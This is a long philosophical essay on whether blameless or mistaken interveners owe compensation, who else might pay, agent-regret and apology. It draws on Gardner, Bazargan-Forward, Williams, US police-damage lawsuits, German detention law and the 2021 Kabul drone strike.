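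Jorgensen Bolinger suggests that paying compensation also teaches people to notice reasons they had missed. Her example is a community where men learn to treat a woman's "no" as an invitation to persuade her. A man who relies on this convention may not be to blame for his ignorance, but having to compensate her could show him and others that the convention is bad. Spafford doubts that we know whether paying has this effect, and thinks an apology would probably teach more, because someone can pay without understanding what went wrong.

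This seems plausible for a person who has never thought about the convention. It is less relevant to the resident, whose evidence was as good as anyone could expect and who may have nothing to learn except that good evidence can mislead. The prospect of paying can still affect what people do beforehand, as it does for householders who seek injunctions. This is a reason for a rule that makes interveners pay, but it does not show that the resident would owe the twin anything without such a rule.

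### Repair as the next best thing

A parent promises to take the children to the beach today and then cannot do it. The reasons for keeping the promise do not disappear at midnight. They now support doing the next best thing, such as going at the earliest opportunity. The legal philosopher John Gardner used this example to explain why people have duties to repair the harm they do. *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice*, a survey of the debate, calls this the continuity view and attributes a version of it to Steel as well. In outline:

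1. Someone who wrongs another person has failed to do what a duty required.
2. The reasons behind the duty survive that failure.
3. Someone who cannot fully do what those reasons support should come as close as possible.
4. Paying compensation is often as close as they can now come.

None of these steps depends on blame. If the resident had a reason not to injure the twin, that reason remains after the blow, and paying for treatment is a way to leave her less injured. Likewise, the householder's interest in an intact door gave the neighbour a reason not to break it, and the apparent danger outweighed that reason without removing it.

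The continuity view depends on what counts as having a reason. A perspectivist may say that the resident had no reason to hold back, because the resident could not have known that the twin was innocent. If so, no earlier reason could continue as a reason to compensate her. The resident now knows that she is hurt and needs money, but so does everyone else who has heard the story, so this knowledge gives the resident no special reason to pay. The neighbour's case is easier, because the neighbour knew that the door belonged to someone who would want it intact. The continuity view therefore covers blameless people who knowingly infringe a right, but it covers the resident only if reasons can depend on facts that a person could not have known.

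Spafford objects that the argument does not single out the infringer. In another of Gardner's examples, a passenger who forgets to pay a bus fare should later post a cheque, because fares keep the buses running. But every passenger has that reason, and a cheque from any of them would do. By the same reasoning, if everyone has a reason to want the twin unharmed, everyone has a reason to pay her bill. Spafford adds that saying the infringer has a special reason because of the infringement simply restates the compensation thesis.

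This is a good objection to the bus example, but promises and injuries seem different from that case. The parent's promise gives the parent, but not the neighbours, a reason to take the children to the beach. Similarly, the duty not to hit people is more than a duty to keep the number of injuries down. Most of us think you may not hit one innocent person to stop two others from each hitting somebody, which suggests that each person has a particular reason not to hit anyone themselves. The resident alone failed to act on that reason with regard to the twin, and so is the only one now trying to make up for it.

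*Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice* raises a different problem, which is that breaking something seems to create a new reason to make amends, separate from the duty to be careful. Suppose you wave your hands about and break a friend's precious porcelain dog. If you apologise, you do so because you broke it, not because you had a duty to be careful with it. This is persuasive about apologies, but less persuasive about paying to have the dog mended, because mending it serves the same interest that gave you a duty to be careful.

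The objection also has some force when money cannot repair the injury. Steel distinguishes payments that prevent or reduce a harm from payments that make up for it in another way. If the blow damaged the twin's knee, money for surgery might stop her from developing arthritis, which is close to not having injured her. If the arthritis is inevitable, money might let her take up the piano instead of running. The second payment may still be fair, but it is harder to describe as the next best thing to not injuring her.

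The continuity view does help explain how much the resident should pay. *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice* asks why the amount should depend on the size of the damage, which the person who caused it often cannot control. The same blow might leave one person with a $400 bill and another with a $400,000 one. If compensation were a penalty, it would be wrong to charge so much more for the same conduct. But if its purpose is to bring the person who pays as close as possible to not having caused the injury, a worse injury requires a larger payment.

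This gives the resident a reason to pay the whole bill, though other reasons can compete with it. A resident who earns $30,000 a year could perhaps pay off $40,000 over time, but could never pay $400,000 without giving up almost everything else. With the larger bill, the most the resident could reasonably pay would cover only a small part of the twin's loss.

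## When should someone other than the intervener pay?

An intervener who earns $30,000 a year cannot pay a $400,000 hospital bill, and one who was trying to help strangers may seem the wrong person to charge at all. In a real emergency, someone else could often pay instead, such as the attacker or the person whose life the intervener saved. In a false alarm, there is usually no attacker and nobody who needed saving.

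### Whoever created the danger or the false appearance

*Compensation and Necessity in War* (Bazargan-Forward 2026, who earlier published as Bazargan) starts with a case of real attack. An aggressor is about to shoot a defender, who can survive only by throwing a bomb. The bomb kills the aggressor and breaks a bystander's arm. The bystander never lost the right not to be hurt, so somebody should pay for the arm. Ideally that would be the aggressor, who acted culpably and left the defender no other way to survive.

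But the aggressor is dead, so the duty to compensate the bystander passes to the defender, because she moved part of her own danger onto the bystander. She might object that the cost came from bad luck and that everyone should share it, as luck egalitarians propose. Bazargan-Forward replies that if nobody can make the others contribute, she still owes at least half.

The same order applies to countries. Suppose a country injures foreign civilians while defending itself against an armed group based abroad. The group should pay first, since its unjust attack made the fighting necessary. Defeated groups such as Al Qaeda rarely have the money, so the duty to pay will often fall on the country that injured the civilians.

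In a false alarm, the closest thing to an aggressor is someone who culpably made the situation look dangerous. A caller who invents a hostage story should pay for the door the police break down. The twin might even have a claim against the serial killer, since anyone who terrorises a town can foresee that frightened people will sometimes hurt the wrong person.

Often, though, a false alarm is nobody's fault, as when a drain smells of gas or the twin knocks at the door. Even when someone is at fault, the victim may never find them, or they may have no money to pay.

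### The people it was meant to protect

Bazargan-Forward then changes the bomb case so that the defender is saving someone else, and so moves a danger from that person to the bystander. If the aggressor can't pay, the person saved should, provided they consented to the rescue.

The condition about consent can exempt a beneficiary from paying anything. Suppose that in 2005 the United States and its allies attacked terrorists in Iraq who would otherwise have struck New York, London or Paris, and that the attack maimed civilians nearby. France was not part of the coalition. On Bazargan-Forward's view, if France had neither asked for nor wanted the help, it would not owe the civilians even a share in proportion to the risk to Paris.

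After a false alarm, the argument for having other people pay has to be that they wanted the protection and would want it again on the same evidence. Suppose the neighbour who smells gas lives in a row of six houses and breaks a $900 door. An explosion could have hurt all six households, so each might pay $150. Neither the neighbour nor the householder would then lose more than anyone else.

The six households could sensibly agree to this in advance. Without an agreement, each can truthfully say afterwards that they were in no danger and never asked anyone to break a door, and Bazargan-Forward's remarks about France seem to support them. The idea also does little for a householder who was the only person at risk, since they would then pay for the whole door. It works best where someone has deliberately arranged for protection, as the manufacturer did by having an AI agent screen its payments,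 whereas the supplier made no such arrangement.

### The public

When a fire or an epidemic threatens a whole town, an intervention protects the public, which seems a good reason to pay for the damage out of taxes. But according to Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, public necessity, unlike private necessity, generally creates no duty to compensate under American law, though there are many exceptions. The rule covers private citizens as well as officials. Someone who burns a stranger's barn to save their own house will probably owe the price of the barn, but may owe nothing if they burn it to save the town.

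Many of the leading cases involve fires. In December 1835 a fire spread through New York's warehouse district on a night so cold that the hydrants froze. It stopped only after the mayor ordered the demolition of several warehouses still full of goods. A state statute compensated the owners of the buildings but not the owners of the goods, who brought a long series of lawsuits.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If officials seize a warehouse in an emergency and use it, the government has to pay. Courts have repeatedly held that it does not have to pay if officials destroy the warehouse instead, although the owner loses it either way. In *Emergency Takings* (2015), Lee finds the rule against paying owners for such destruction hard to justify.

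In Lee's view, judges have confused two kinds of necessity. "Destruction necessity" exists when officials need to destroy property to deal with an emergency, and "noncompensation necessity" exists when the government cannot afford to pay for it. A fire at the end of the street can make it necessary to destroy a warehouse without making the city unable to pay for it the following year.

Even if the city really is short of money, Lee thinks it should pay what it can. Suppose the owners' losses total $50 million and the city can spare only $20 million. It could pay each owner 40% of their loss, so a merchant who lost $10,000 worth of cloth would receive $4,000.

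Lee finds other arguments for leaving owners unpaid largely unpersuasive. One is that the owner lost nothing because the fire would have destroyed the warehouse anyway. Whatever its merits in a real fire, this argument fails after a false alarm. If the wind turns an hour after the demolition, the fire would not have destroyed the warehouse. Lee quotes a treatise on torts by Dobbs and colleagues, which holds that the public should pay even if the city "was not in fact saved", because officials destroyed the property for a public purpose.

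Another argument, that owners can buy insurance, holds for fires, but policies often exclude damage that the government causes. Several people learned this after police damaged their homes or businesses.

### Innocent owners and the police

In June 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, were looking for a murder suspect who they believed had opened his Facebook account through the internet connection at Amy Hadley's home. They watched the house and saw no sign of him, but the next day somebody used the account from the same connection, and they got a warrant. Hadley's fifteen-year-old son, the only person inside, came out when they called. Hadley arrived and told them she had no connection with the suspect. The police then fired thirty canisters of tear gas into the house, broke windows and punched holes in the walls.

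The suspect had never been there. The damage came to about $16,000, and Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that her insurance covered only part of it.

In *Hadley v. City of South Bend* (2025), the Seventh Circuit rejected Hadley's claim for compensation. Judge Kolar followed an earlier decision that the Fifth Amendment does not require payment for damage that police do while carrying out a lawful search warrant. He pointed out that she could have sued under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but she had not argued that the search was unreasonable. Greater care by the police therefore made it harder for her to get compensation.

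In Carlos Pena's case, the police were right about where the suspect was. An armed fugitive threw Pena out of his print shop in Los Angeles and barricaded himself inside. After thirteen hours, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters into the shop, causing damage that Pena put at more than $60,000. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), Judge Bennett held that the government does not have to compensate owners for destruction that is reasonable and necessary for public safety. Judge Friedland agreed with the result but reasoned that property rights had never included a right to resist a lawful search or arrest, so the police had infringed no right of Pena's. Her reasoning is a legal version of the specificationist view that rights contain their own exceptions.

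Bennett's test is hard to apply to a mistake, because it is unclear whether "necessary" depends on the facts or on the evidence. Gassing Hadley's house was unnecessary on the facts, since no fugitive was inside. Pena's case somewhat supports judging by the evidence, because the fugitive had already escaped before the police went in. But Pena accepted that the officers had acted reasonably, so the judges did not have to settle the point.

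In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that it was still an "open question" whether the lower courts' various approaches fit the Court's precedents.

Some owners have had more success under state constitutions. A police SWAT team wrecked Vicki Baker's home in McKinney, Texas, while pursuing a fugitive in 2020. Her federal constitutional claim failed, but a judge awarded her $59,656.59 plus interest under the Texas constitution, according to the Institute for Justice's *VICTORY* (2025). The institute, a law firm that represents her and other owners, reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling That City Must Compensate Innocent Woman* (2026) that the award survived the city's appeal. According to the legal blog page *SWAT takings*, Georgia's highest court also held in September 2026 that the state cannot defeat such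 a claim just by showing that it was using its police power.

The case for making the public pay is strong here. Everyone in South Bend benefits when the police look for a murder suspect, and compensating Hadley would have cost each of the city's roughly 100,000 residents about 16 cents. The Institute for Justice's *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026) found that governments often refuse such claims even though they could easily afford them. The institute has an obvious interest in that finding, but the sums in these cases make it easy to believe. None of these cases comes close to Lee's "noncompensation necessity".

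### The wrong house

Before dawn on 18 October 2017, an FBI team broke down the door of Trina Martin's home in Atlanta and set off a stun grenade. Agents handcuffed her partner, Toi Cliatt, and held her at gunpoint while her seven-year-old son screamed in another room. SCOTUSblog reports that the team leader's personal GPS device had directed him to the wrong address, and that an officer realised this after seeing some mail. The team apologised and left for the right house.

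The couple sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims against the United States for many wrongs by its employees. One exception covers "discretionary" decisions, roughly those the government leaves to an official's judgement. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived the lawsuit but held that this exception can apply even to intentional wrongs by law enforcement officers. Reason reported at the time that the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, still had to decide whether raiding the wrong house counts as a discretionary act.

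In October 2026 a three-judge panel ruled that the exception protected the government. ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026) reports that the panel still let the family sue the team leader, because a jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake. The judges also encouraged the full court to reconsider the precedents that bound them. In late November the court was still considering whether to do so, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Martin v. United States*.

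A jury can now make the team leader pay if it finds he was careless, but if it finds he was careful, the family will probably get nothing. The government sent him, so it seems fairer for the government to pay in both cases, and then to discipline him or recover the money from him if he was careless.

### Paying people who turn out to be innocent

German law separates these questions more clearly. Under a 1971 statute, the state compensates people detained before trial, even lawfully, if a court later acquits them or, in many cases, if prosecutors drop the charges. Since 2020 it has paid at least €75 a day for the loss of liberty, plus compensation for any financial loss. Someone who spent sixty days in jail and lost €6,000 in wages would receive €4,500 for the time and €6,000 for the wages. People who brought the detention on themselves, deliberately or through gross negligence, receive nothing.

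German courts apply a similar idea when police act against an apparent danger. They judge whether the officers were allowed to act by how things looked at the time, but they decide compensation by the actual facts. A person who proved harmless and was not responsible for the appearance of danger can generally claim compensation, so someone in Hadley's position would have a good case.

Some guilty people will receive compensation under the detention statute, because an acquittal shows only that prosecutors failed to prove the charge. This is tolerable because the alternative is to make every acquitted defendant prove their innocence, which many innocent people could not do.

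### A common fund

Compensation for a false alarm could come from a shared fund instead of the authority that raised it. Everyone who might cause or suffer that kind of mistake would pay a little into the fund, and the people who suffer one could be compensated even if there was no culprit or the intervener had no money.

A fund would suit reports of child abuse particularly well. Suppose teachers in one state make 1,000 reports a year. If, as before, 30% are right and each false alarm costs a family $20,000, the false alarms would cost $14 million, or $7 for each of the state's two million households. Teachers would have no financial reason to keep quiet, and no family would bear a large loss to protect other people's children.

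Interveners may take less care if somebody else always pays. The fund can reduce this risk by reclaiming its money from anyone who was careless or dishonest. A fund is harder to set up for mistakes as rare and varied as the resident's.

Another problem, according to Bazargan-Forward, is that helping a community does not repay the particular people one has harmed. In 2019 Congress allocated $10 million through the main U.S. aid agency to help Afghan civilians harmed in the war, about 65 times what the Defense Department paid out in Afghanistan that year. Most of the aid money went to general projects. A new hospital helps a community, but it does not compensate a man nearby for losing his house. A common fund avoids this objection only if it pays individuals.

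### Can failing to pay make the act wrong?

So far we have assumed that the intervention was permissible and that only the bill remains. Bazargan-Forward argues that the two are connected. In the case of the bomb and the broken arm, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Defensive harm is permissible only if it is necessary, which means that no less harmful option would do the job as well.
2. The defender can throw the bomb and then pay for the bystander's arm, or throw the bomb and refuse to pay.
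3. Both options stop the attack, but refusing to pay leaves the bystander worse off.
4. So throwing the bomb and refusing to pay is unnecessarily harmful, and therefore wrong.

Paying also costs the defender something, but Bazargan-Forward gives this cost less weight because the defender owes the money. The defender is like a restaurant customer, who may eat the meal only if she goes on to pay for it. Until the defender has paid or refused, there may be no fact about whether she acted permissibly.

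This account is close to Keeton's conditional fault, but improves on it by giving a reason for the condition. It also avoids condemning people who have no money, because a defender fails to compensate only if she could have paid.

A natural objection is that throwing the bomb was fine and only the later refusal was wrong. Bazargan-Forward thinks this is arbitrary, since we could equally take the refusal as given and say that she should not have thrown the bomb. This is not entirely convincing, because if you order dinner intending to pay and decide to run only when the bill comes, it seems odd to say that you were wrong to eat the meal. The argument works better for a government that has decided in advance not to compensate civilians, because it chooses the attack and the uncompensated harm together.

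The case for compensation can also extend to mistakes. An army that knows some of its evidence will be misleading can attack and then either compensate the victims of its errors or leave them uncompensated. If it compensates them, it gets the same protection and does less harm.

### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the American evacuation. Three days later, American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one by drone for about eight hours. It stopped at a building they associated with Islamic State, and they saw men load it with containers they took for explosives. When it pulled into a courtyard, they fired a missile at it.

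The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The containers held water. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". On 17 September, after journalists had cast serious doubt on that account, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, called it a mistake and apologised. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He called it an "honest mistake", though video showed a child in the area two minutes before the missile hit. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

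The operators' honest mistake may not have been reasonable. Under Spafford's test, that depends on what the evidence would have indicated had they gathered it properly, and confirmation bias is a reason to think they did not. If the mistake was unreasonable, the strike violated the family's rights, and Bazargan-Forward holds that no later payment can make a violation permissible. But the family's claim to compensation does not depend on whether the mistake was reasonable.

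Islamic State might owe the family something because it had given the Americans good reason to be afraid, but nobody expects it to pay. The strike was meant to protect American forces and the people around them at the airport, so the United States was both the intervener and the main intended beneficiary. It could also easily afford to pay.

In October 2021 the Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help moving to the United States, without saying how much it would pay. A year later some of the relatives were still waiting to leave Afghanistan, and the government had not announced any payment.

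The United States has long described condolence payments as expressions of sympathy, not acknowledgements of responsibility. According to a 2020 Defense Department memorandum quoted by Bazargan-Forward, the payments are meant to maintain friendly relations with people where American forces are operating. The last American troops left Kabul the day after the strike, so by that standard there was little reason to pay the Ahmadis. If the money is compensation, the troops' departure makes no difference, and a long delay adds to what is owed.

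## What is agent-regret, and what does it ask of the agent?

Suppose an insurer pays the twin's whole $40,000 hospital bill a week after the mistaken resident knocks her unconscious. Most people would still expect the resident to feel bad about what happened, and would think less of a resident who heard about the payment and gave the twin no further thought.

The philosopher Bernard Williams named agent-regret in his essay "Moral Luck", which Voyiakis (2020), in *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability*, quotes at length. In Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by saying it was not his fault, but they would have some doubt about a driver who accepted this "too blandly or readily".

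Agent-regret is regret about something one has done oneself, and it does not require any belief that one was at fault. It differs from its neighbours as follows:

| Feeling | What the person regrets | Who can feel it | Belief that one was at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | That the child died | Anyone | No |
| Agent-regret | "That I killed the child" | Only the driver | No |
| Remorse or guilt | "That I wrongly killed the child" | Only the driver | Yes |

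Remorse and guilt differ mainly in focus, since remorse is about the wrongful act and guilt is more about oneself and what one deserves.

A person can feel agent-regret without regretting the outcome. Wojtowicz's *The Purity of Agent-Regret* describes a member of a firing squad who thinks the convict deserved to die but regrets having killed him. Firing squads often load one rifle with a blank, so that each member can believe that someone else fired the fatal shots. The blank would be pointless if the only thing they might regret were the convict's death.

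### What insurance cannot replace

Williams expected the driver to want to do something for the family that would at least symbolise recompense. But he didn't think a willingness to pay always expresses agent-regret, because someone may simply think it unfair to leave the victim with the cost. To tell the two attitudes apart, Williams imagined an insurance policy whose premiums somebody had already paid. If hearing that the victim had received the insurance money would end the driver's unease, the driver sees the accident only as an outsider would.

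In *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*, Wojtowicz (2018) gives the example of Maddie, who accidentally smashes Zack's vase. She could say "I'm so sorry I smashed it", or she could say that it is a shame the vase got smashed, as any other friend of Zack's might. She may be willing to pay in either case, but if she takes the second view, she has nothing more to do once an insurer has paid.

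So anyone could pay the hospital bill, but the resident may still have something to do after someone else has paid it, such as visiting the twin or explaining what happened.

### The case against the feeling

Agent-regret is puzzling because we seem to want people to feel it and then to talk them out of it. We tell the driver he shouldn't feel terrible, but we think less of him if he doesn't, even though he only believes what we would have told him.

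Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *"False positive" emotions, responsibility, and moral character*, ran six studies on whether feeling guilty about an accident might be good for a person's reputation. They found that observers expect people who cause accidents to feel "false positive" emotions, which arise even though they are not appropriate to the situation.

Observers may be treating guilt as evidence of character. This would explain the mixed message, but it would not show that the driver has anything to feel guilty about. The studies were about accidents, so they are a less certain guide to what people expect from someone who struck another person on purpose.

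David Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, offers several other explanations that would make the feeling useful but mistaken. (He is not the Sussmann who wrote about private necessity.) People tend to excuse themselves, so a decent driver would suspect that he was at fault until someone less biased had cleared him. Withholding an owed apology is also worse than offering an unnecessary one. And grieving parents may need someone to blame for a while, so it would be cruel for the driver to correct them, even if their anger is unjustified.

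Self-doubt cannot fully explain agent-regret. Jordan MacKenzie, in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, imagines serving clam chowder to a guest whose shellfish allergy neither of them knows about. The guest spends a week in hospital. The cook has no reason to suspect herself of carelessness, but it would be odd if she felt no worse than anyone else and had no wish to apologise. The resident has more grounds for self-doubt than the cook, since the resident could always have looked for another second before striking.

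### Three defences of agent-regret

Sussman eventually defends the feeling as rational, using an idea he calls blameless antagonism. The child would have been entitled to stop the lorry by force if she could, even though the driver had done nothing wrong. Bad luck had made them enemies. Once the danger is over, the driver and the child's parents need a way to acknowledge together that they are no longer enemies. We have no special ritual for this, so we borrow the one for wrongdoing, in which the driver asks for forgiveness and the parents tell him there is nothing to forgive. If they never tell him so, he may in time stop waiting and forgive himself.

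This fits a mistaken defender even better than the driver. In one of Sussman's examples, a man attacks you because he reasonably mistakes the rake in your hand for a rifle. You may fight back, and once you do, he may defend himself against you. The resident and the twin were in much the same position. Sussman also extends the account to some refusals, such as when a homeowner reasonably fears a stranger and won't let them in to call an ambulance.

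But the account explains the request for forgiveness better than it explains compensation. Sussman compares the driver's request to his own offers to pay for dinner with his much richer father, which are sincere even though he expects his father to refuse. The twin, however, has a $40,000 bill, and a ritual in which she was expected to refuse help with it would be a poor one.

Julie Tannenbaum's 2007 defence of agent-regret starts from the driver's values. The driver broke no obligation, but he values not harming people, and what he did fell short of that value. His feeling is therefore an accurate judgement about his action, even though he is not to blame. Tannenbaum compares him with a tennis player who loses a match because of bad weather and regrets losing. A mistaken intervention falls short in two ways, because it harms someone innocent and protects no one.

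MacKenzie objects to Tannenbaum's account that we admire a tennis player who shrugs off bad luck, but not a driver who does. She also thinks the child's parents would want the driver to make amends because he felt he owed it to them, not because he wanted to reaffirm his values. The second objection seems stronger. Tannenbaum can answer the first by saying that a child's life matters more than a tennis match, but on her account the driver still focuses on his own record when he should focus on the family.

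MacKenzie proposes instead that agent-regret belongs to a social practice for coping with bad luck, in which the driver temporarily plays the "bad guy", and that we should judge it by the rules of that practice. The practice gives the parents someone to be angry with and later forgive, and it gives the driver a way to move on.

### Taking the agent seriously without blame

Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, thinks nobody should have to play this part. To receive forgiveness, the driver would have to repent of perfectly acceptable behaviour, or pretend to. The parents might also come to believe that he was careless, and hate him more.

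Wojtowicz takes his main example from a *New Yorker* article about people who have accidentally killed someone. A woman whom the article calls Patricia was driving when the sun blinded her, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. Wojtowicz stipulates that she was not at fault. She asked the state's attorney to lock her up. She couldn't bear it when her friends kept telling her that it was just an accident. "I hit him!" she said. "Why does nobody understand this?"

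Wojtowicz suggests that Patricia wanted punishment because it would at least have recognised that she had done something. Her friends meant to say that she was not at fault, but they seemed to be saying that the death had merely happened near her. He recommends responses that acknowledge that she killed someone without treating her as a murderer or reducing her to what she did. Someone like her might explain to the family what happened, repair whatever she can, or meet them so that each side understands what the death has meant to the other.

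The resident's friends could not honestly say it was just an accident, so they would probably say, "Anyone would have done the same." This at least recognises that the resident made a choice, but it could be just as frustrating to hear, because it changes the subject from what the resident did to what other people would have done.

### Regretting what one would do again

Unlike the driver, who never meant to hit anybody, the resident deliberately struck the person in the doorway, but was mistaken about who she was and what she intended. Williams thought an agent's special relation to the harm might be even stronger in such cases, where "agency is fuller than in such an accident ...". Oedipus, whom he discussed elsewhere, killed a man without knowing it was his father.

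The neighbour who smelled gas is a different case, because the neighbour broke the door on purpose, knowing that it belonged to someone else. This is closer to the case of Agamemnon, who in Greek legend knowingly sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to war. Wojtowicz sets such choices aside because the agent knows in advance that there will be something to regret. But the neighbour's case differs from Agamemnon's because breaking the door prevented nothing, whereas the sacrifice achieved its purpose.

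Regretting a choice that one would make again may seem incoherent. The driver can wish he had taken another road that morning without contradicting anything he believes. The resident, however, still thinks that striking was the right decision on the evidence, and would strike again on the same evidence. If regret always included a resolution to act differently, the resident could not sincerely feel it.

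But regret need not include one. *An encompassing account of regret* (2025) defines regret as discomfort at how things are or will be, when they seem worse than some other possible state of affairs, given something we value. On this definition, the resident can regret having hit an innocent woman without regretting the decision to defend the house. Sussman thinks the driver's apology need express only a wish about the past: "would that I could undo this particular thing I have done". The resident can sincerely say the same.

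If anything, the resident therefore has reason to feel more regret than the driver, not less, because the resident chose to strike and cannot say, as the driver can, "I never meant to touch her."

### From the wish to repair to a duty to pay

Voyiakis thinks Williams never argued that, because the driver ought to feel agent-regret and agent-regret includes a wish to make amends, the driver ought to pay. On Voyiakis's reading, Williams described what the driver would probably feel and added that the driver should not be in a hurry to stop feeling it. Williams did call it "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings towards anyone, but that remark is about a whole life, not about what the driver owes this family.

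Two later philosophers, Susan Wolf and David Enoch, went further. Wolf thinks there is an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for more than an impartial observer would assign to you. Enoch thinks we have a power to take on such responsibility, and that the law has some reason to help us use it. He worries about New Zealand's accident scheme, which replaces most private lawsuits over personal injury with public insurance. The scheme pays the victim, but it may leave the person who caused the injury with no formal way to take responsibility.

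Voyiakis replies that people can apologise or look out for a victim without the law's help. If the law encouraged them to take on extra responsibility, a practice that is admirable because it is occasional could become something everyone expects. He also compares public insurance to airbags and automatic brakes, which make great driving skill less necessary. We don't think worse of drivers who lack that skill, and good public insurance might similarly make it optional to take personal responsibility for accidents.

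He is persuasive about the money. If a public fund pays the twin's bill in full, it is hard to see what she would gain if the resident paid it instead. The comparison works less well for the other things the resident might do, because the twin cannot learn from a fund why the resident struck her.

Voyiakis also warns that someone who takes responsibility too quickly can stop other people from finding out what happened. If the resident immediately accepts all responsibility, nobody may ask whether the police circulated a poor description of the killer.

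Agent-regret would in any case be a strange basis for a debt. If the debt depended on the feeling, a callous resident would owe the twin less than a sensitive resident would, even though the twin's bill would be the same. The feeling and the debt, if there is one, probably both arise from what the resident did to her.

In *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, Tannenbaum (2018) describes Mary, who promises to collect her neighbour from the airport and leaves in good time. But she has forgotten an announcement about roadworks, and she arrives so late that the neighbour has already paid for an expensive taxi. Tannenbaum argues that Mary did nothing wrong, since careful people sometimes forget things, but that she still has something to make up to her neighbour. Even if a mutual friend explains the delay, Mary needs to speak to the neighbour herself.

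Mary could have remembered the roadworks, whereas the resident had no way to know about the twin. Tannenbaum puts harm from bad luck in a separate category, but holds that it too can call for repair by the person who caused it. She leaves open what form the repair should take. An agent may therefore have a reason to respond that bystanders lack, but showing that the agent must pay $40,000 still requires the compensation thesis or something like it.

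Agent-regret most directly supports a wish to repair, along with a modest duty not to walk away. The resident should find out how the twin is and answer her questions, even if someone else pays the bill.

### Can an institution have agent-regret?

*Reparations for Police Killings* (2019) applies the idea to cities and their police departments. After a shooting, American officials usually discuss only whether the officer acted reasonably, not whether the person killed had done anything to lose the right not to be killed. But if you reasonably take someone else's raincoat because it looks like yours, you still have to give it back when you discover the mistake.

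The article therefore proposes that officials should offer reparations whenever police kill someone who had not lost that right, even if the officer's mistake was reasonable. They should offer about as much money as a successful lawsuit would bring, make an official apology, and ask the family what else would help. One model is the University of Cincinnati's agreement with the family of Samuel DuBose, whom a university police officer shot dead at a traffic stop in 2015. It included a payment, an apology from the university's president, a memorial on campus, free tuition for his children and a seat for the family on a council for police reform. (The article does not treat that shooting as a reasonable mistake, and prosecutors charged the officer.)

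When the officer acted reasonably, the article bases reparations on "institutional agent-regret". The city should admit that its police killed the person and offer reparations to express regret for what it did, much as the lorry driver might.

The article assumes that institutions can be agents, citing the philosopher Philip Pettit. This is plausible, since a police department makes decisions and carries them out through its officers. But if agent-regret is a painful feeling, an agent must also be able to feel in order to have it. The officer and the chief who approved the operation may feel it. A mayor who took office a year later can feel only a spectator's regret, and the city has no mind of its own, apart from the people in it, that could feel agent-regret.

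A defender could say that an institution has agent-regret when it does what a person with agent-regret would do. Williams's insurance test can then be applied to institutions. One authority told reporters that a settlement was "a business decision by insurers" and did not reflect the police department's view of its officers' conduct. When Chicago settled with the family of Laquan McDonald, a teenager killed by its police, the agreement stated that the city "denies allegations of wrongdoing and further denies any liability". Both payments were meant to close the matter. American condolence payments in Afghanistan were similar, since they expressed sympathy that any government could have offered. A city that pays, admits that its officer killed an innocent person and keeps talking to the family does something that its insurer could not do for it.

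This is a useful standard for judging institutions, but the family's claim does not depend on it. The article also argues that killing someone who has not lost the right to life wrongs that person, however reasonable the officer was. This is a stronger basis for reparations. Even if cities cannot regret anything, the family has lost just as much, and the city's police have still killed someone who had a right not to be killed.

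## Can one apologise for an act that was justified?

Suppose the mistaken resident visits the twin in hospital and says, "I'm sorry I hit you. On the same evidence, I would do it again." Both sentences are true, but the second seems to take back the first, because we normally expect an apology to admit fault and promise that the act won't happen again. *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Bennett, 2026) quotes a Caribbean commission that wants European governments to apologise for slavery and colonialism. In the commission's view, a full apology accepts responsibility, commits to non-repetition and pledges repair, and the "statements of regret" that governments have offered fall short. The resident could pledge repair, but was not at fault and cannot honestly promise to act differently on the same evidence.

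But saying nothing seems worse. Adam Smith discussed a rider whose horse suddenly becomes uncontrollable and injures a pedestrian. *More than Words* (Helmreich, 2013) quotes Smith's remark that people regard it as "the highest brutality" for the rider not to apologise. Smith found this puzzling, since the rider is as innocent as any bystander.

### Does an apology need a wrong?

The philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal he calls the categorical apology, in which the speaker accepts blame. Pino-Emhart (2020), in *The Value of Apologies in Law and Morality*, explains that "I'm sorry, but I didn't see you" falls short of this ideal because the speaker, by offering an excuse, accepts only part of the blame. Smith allows other kinds of apology, but once wrote that apologies for accidents seem to have "no more meaning than expressions of sympathy".

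Sympathy is not enough here. A hospital porter can tell the twin he is sorry about her injury, but the resident needs to say something that the porter can't. John Gardner's "model apology", which Pino-Emhart mentions in a note, comes closer. The speaker expresses a "heartfelt wish that things had been otherwise with what she did", but need not wish, all things considered, that she had acted differently. The resident can sincerely apologise in this way and still stand by the decision to strike.

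Other accounts require a wrong but perhaps not blame. Andrew I. Cohen's book, discussed in Wringe (2024), treats apologies as offers to repair wrongdoing. If Jorgensen Bolinger is right that the resident wronged the twin despite having good evidence, the resident could offer to repair that wrong without accepting blame. Zimmerman thinks the twin had no right against the blow, so he could not call what the resident says to her an apology in Cohen's sense.

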